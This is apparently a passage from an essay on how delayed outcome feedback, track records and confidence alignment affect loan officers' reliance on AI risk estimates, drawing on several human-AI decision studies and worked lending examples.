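It is unclear how much a game that lasts minutes reveals about work with delays of months. Players had to remember at most seven rounds of decisions, while a loan officer who approves a loan in March has made hundreds of others by the time it defaults in December. Her unaided memory of why she followed the AI will probably be much worse. But each default belongs to one loan, while the game gave one score for a whole series of decisions. If the lender logged the AI's advice and the officer's first judgment, it can see who favored the loan without relying on memory. It may still not know whether the default was due to a mistaken estimate by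 the AI, a false pay slip or bad luck.

People can also blame whoever is most visible. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. All the schedules ended up correct, but people trusted the adviser less if they had seen a mistake. When an AI caught the mistake, they did not trust the AI any more than usual. The study involved only one interaction and no delay, but the result suggests that people may not give an AI credit for problems it prevents, so a lender that asks staff which of its safeguards are useful could get a misleading answer.

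### Trusting a failing AI and doubting its replacement

Delay can lead loan officers to rely on the AI too much and then too little, even if they respond sensibly to the defaults they hear about. Suppose an officer makes 64 loans a month on the AI's advice and learns of each default six months after making the loan. Normally, 5% of the loans the AI recommends default. From March to June the AI fails and the default rate rises to 15%. In July the lender installs a new version that brings the rate back to 5%.

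| Period | Default rate on the loans she is making | Defaults she hears of each month |
|---|---|---|
| March to June | 15% | About 3 |
| July and August | 5% | About 3 |
| September to December | 5% | About 10 |
| From January | 5% | About 3 |

While the AI is failing, she hears of only the usual number of defaults and has no reason to doubt it. She learns of the extra defaults in September, when the new version is working well. The loans from March to June lose the lender $50 each on average, or $12,800 in all. If she reacts by rejecting half of the new version's sound recommendations from September to December, the lender gives up another $6,400 in profit. The lender could avoid much of the second loss by reporting each default under the month of the loan and the version of the AI that recommended it.

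The experiments with GPT-4.5 suggest that over-reliance may be present from the start, though people sometimes describe it as building up while an AI appears to be working. When students got no feedback in the second experiment, their willingness to follow the AI started high and showed no steady change over five conversations. Their willingness could change with longer use, but an officer may already rely too much on a failing AI in her first week.

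The best evidence on how people regain trust after learning that an AI was wrong comes from a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). Participants saw a simulated AI answer 60 invented questions and state its confidence each time. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right and found out immediately after each bet. One group saw normal answers throughout. In other groups, the AI gave several confident wrong answers in a row after the first ten questions, then returned to normal.

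| Confident wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct bets after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors could judge the AI's answers almost as well as those who had seen none. But they still bet about a fifth less, and their earnings grew more slowly. Mistrust also spread to kinds of question the AI had not got wrong. When the AI made its errors only on mathematics or only on trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that kind of question and by 0.5 cents on the other. An officer who sees the AI fail on applicants with new jobs may likewise start to doubt its advice on those with steady jobs.

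Some of this caution was reasonable. In normal operation, the simulated AI never gave a wrong answer with more than 55% confidence, so five errors at 70% or more were a clear sign that something had gone wrong. People couldn't know whether it would happen again.

In an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, a single confident error reduced people's bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance. This provides little support for the common idea that one striking failure destroys trust. One large default might alarm an officer more than losing a few cents, but the experiment can't show this. It also didn't test late failures, since people learned the result of every bet immediately. Late failures may be more damaging if they arrive together, as in the example of the officer who suddenly hears of ten defaults a month.

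### Does feedback improve decisions?

Researchers have rarely tested whether outcome feedback helps people work with AI. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions, only six of which gave participants any feedback on outcomes. They also reanalyzed 74 studies from an earlier review, which had found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Most of the 74 had a single session with no practice or feedback, and ten included feedback in at least some conditions.

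The researchers compared each team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and measured the difference in standard deviations. Teams without feedback scored −0.17 and teams with feedback +0.12. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so the evidence for a benefit is weak. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with teams scoring −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Explanations may help only once people have learned from results which ones to believe.

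None of the 74 studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks, although the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues allowed for each of a dozen other differences in turn. Only 24 of the 370 results came from teams with both feedback and explanations. Feedback probably helps, but the exact figures are too uncertain to rely on.

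A lender can also use the old applications on which it can score its officers to give them prompt feedback. That feedback should summarize many loans, because the results from a batch of 40 files, for example, depend too much on luck. Suppose an officer sees 20 loans to borrowers with steady jobs, who default at 4%, and 20 to borrowers with new jobs, who default at 15%. About one time in six, the new-job group will have no more defaults than the steady-job group. The lender would teach her more by telling her after each decision how a large number of similar loans turned out.

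Monthly reports on matured loans could do the same for current work. The experiments described here gave feedback at once, delayed it by a few minutes or withheld it, so they can't show whether officers would change their behavior after reading about decisions they made nine months earlier. The lender could find out by sending the reports to a random half of its officers, then testing all of them on old files whose results it knows. With ten officers, the test would detect only a very large effect, so several lenders might have to run it together.

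### A track record on similar cases

The information in such reports matters as much as their timing. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to predict whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the others saw predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Some participants saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw its overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

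The researchers produced the last figure by training a second model to sort people into groups by how often the AI was wrong about them. This model predicted the AI's mistakes with only 66% accuracy, but participants who saw its figures were better at judging when to trust the AI. Confidence scores helped too, though apparently slightly less.

It is less clear whether showing people the AI's overall accuracy of 80% helped. Behzad and colleagues report that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that overall accuracy did not improve decisions at all. The later finding makes sense, because people can't use a figure that is the same for every case to decide which recommendations to reject. The figure could still help people who follow an accurate AI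 too rarely.

Gurney and colleagues also report that the AI's record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. That is surprising if the experiments are the same as those of Behzad and colleagues, who chose cases so that whenever the AI's confidence was above 80%, its record on similar people was too. Perhaps the record was high but less extreme than the confidence score, so people found it less convincing.

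The lender could offer its officers the same kind of information:

| What the officer sees | Loans | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| All loans approved on the AI's advice | 640 | 32 (5%) |
| Applicants with steady jobs | 580 | 23 (4%) |
| Applicants with new jobs | 60 | 9 (15%) |

An officer who saw only the first row would have no reason to doubt the AI's advice about an applicant with a new job. The last row would give her a reason, although 60 loans are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Dividing applicants into smaller groups would make the percentages more relevant but less certain, so the lender should show the number of loans beside each percentage.

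A track record doesn't solve the problem of delay. Participants in the income experiment learned the right answer after every decision, so the experiment tested the record only as an addition to feedback. A lender's record would also be at least nine months old, so it should include the version of the AI it covers.

### Why a calibrated probability may not be enough

Officers may need more than the risk estimate that a well-calibrated AI already gives them for each applicant. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) explain why in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. People combine the AI's confidence with their own, and the combination can mislead them even if the AI's probabilities are right on average.

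Suppose the AI gives 200 applicants a default risk of 8% each, and 16 of them would default, so it is calibrated. Half of the applicants make a good impression on the loan officer and half make a bad one. Neither she nor the AI knows that some of those who impress her have had practice at interviews because other lenders have already turned them down.

| | Applicants | AI's estimate | True default rate | Profit or loss per loan |
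|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good impression | 100 | 8% | 12% | −$20 |
| Bad impression | 100 | 8% | 4% | +$60 |

At 8%, each loan should earn the lender a little, so the officer goes by her impression of each applicant. She approves those who made a good impression and declines those who made a bad one, and the lender loses $2,000. If she had followed the AI and approved everyone, the lender would have earned $4,000. Approving only the applicants who made a bad impression would have earned the most, $6,000, but a sensible officer wouldn't think to do that.

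Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the underlying problem a lack of *alignment* between the AI's confidence and the person's. They measure it by the largest drop in the true probability of success when neither the AI nor the person has become less confident:

alignment error = max [P(*Y* = 1 | *a*, *h*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *a*′, *h*′)], for *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′.

Here *Y* = 1 means that the borrower repays, *a* and *a*′ are two levels of the AI's confidence in repayment, and *h* and *h*′ are two levels of the officer's confidence. In the example, the AI's confidence is the same for both groups. The officer's confidence is higher for the first group, but 88% of that group repays compared with 96% of the second, so the alignment error is 8 percentage points. A person who reasonably trusts higher confidence can lose more when this error is larger.

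The researchers tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the color of a card drawn from the whole pile, and could revise their guess after seeing a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence. The researchers varied alignment by controlling which cards players saw. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess. But the choice of cards also changed how good the players' own information was, which may account for some of the difference.

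In another group, the researchers kept the misleading cards and adjusted the AI's confidence to fit the players' confidence. This raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the gain required data from another 302 players. For the loan officer, the equivalent would be an AI that asks for her view first, then gives a risk of 12% for applicants who impressed her and 4% for those who did not.

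To make that adjustment, the lender would need to know each officer's first judgment. It would also need about 180 matured loans in each group to detect the difference reliably. Officers would normally decline applicants who made a bad impression, so the lender would have to approve some of them at random to learn that only 4% of such applicants default.
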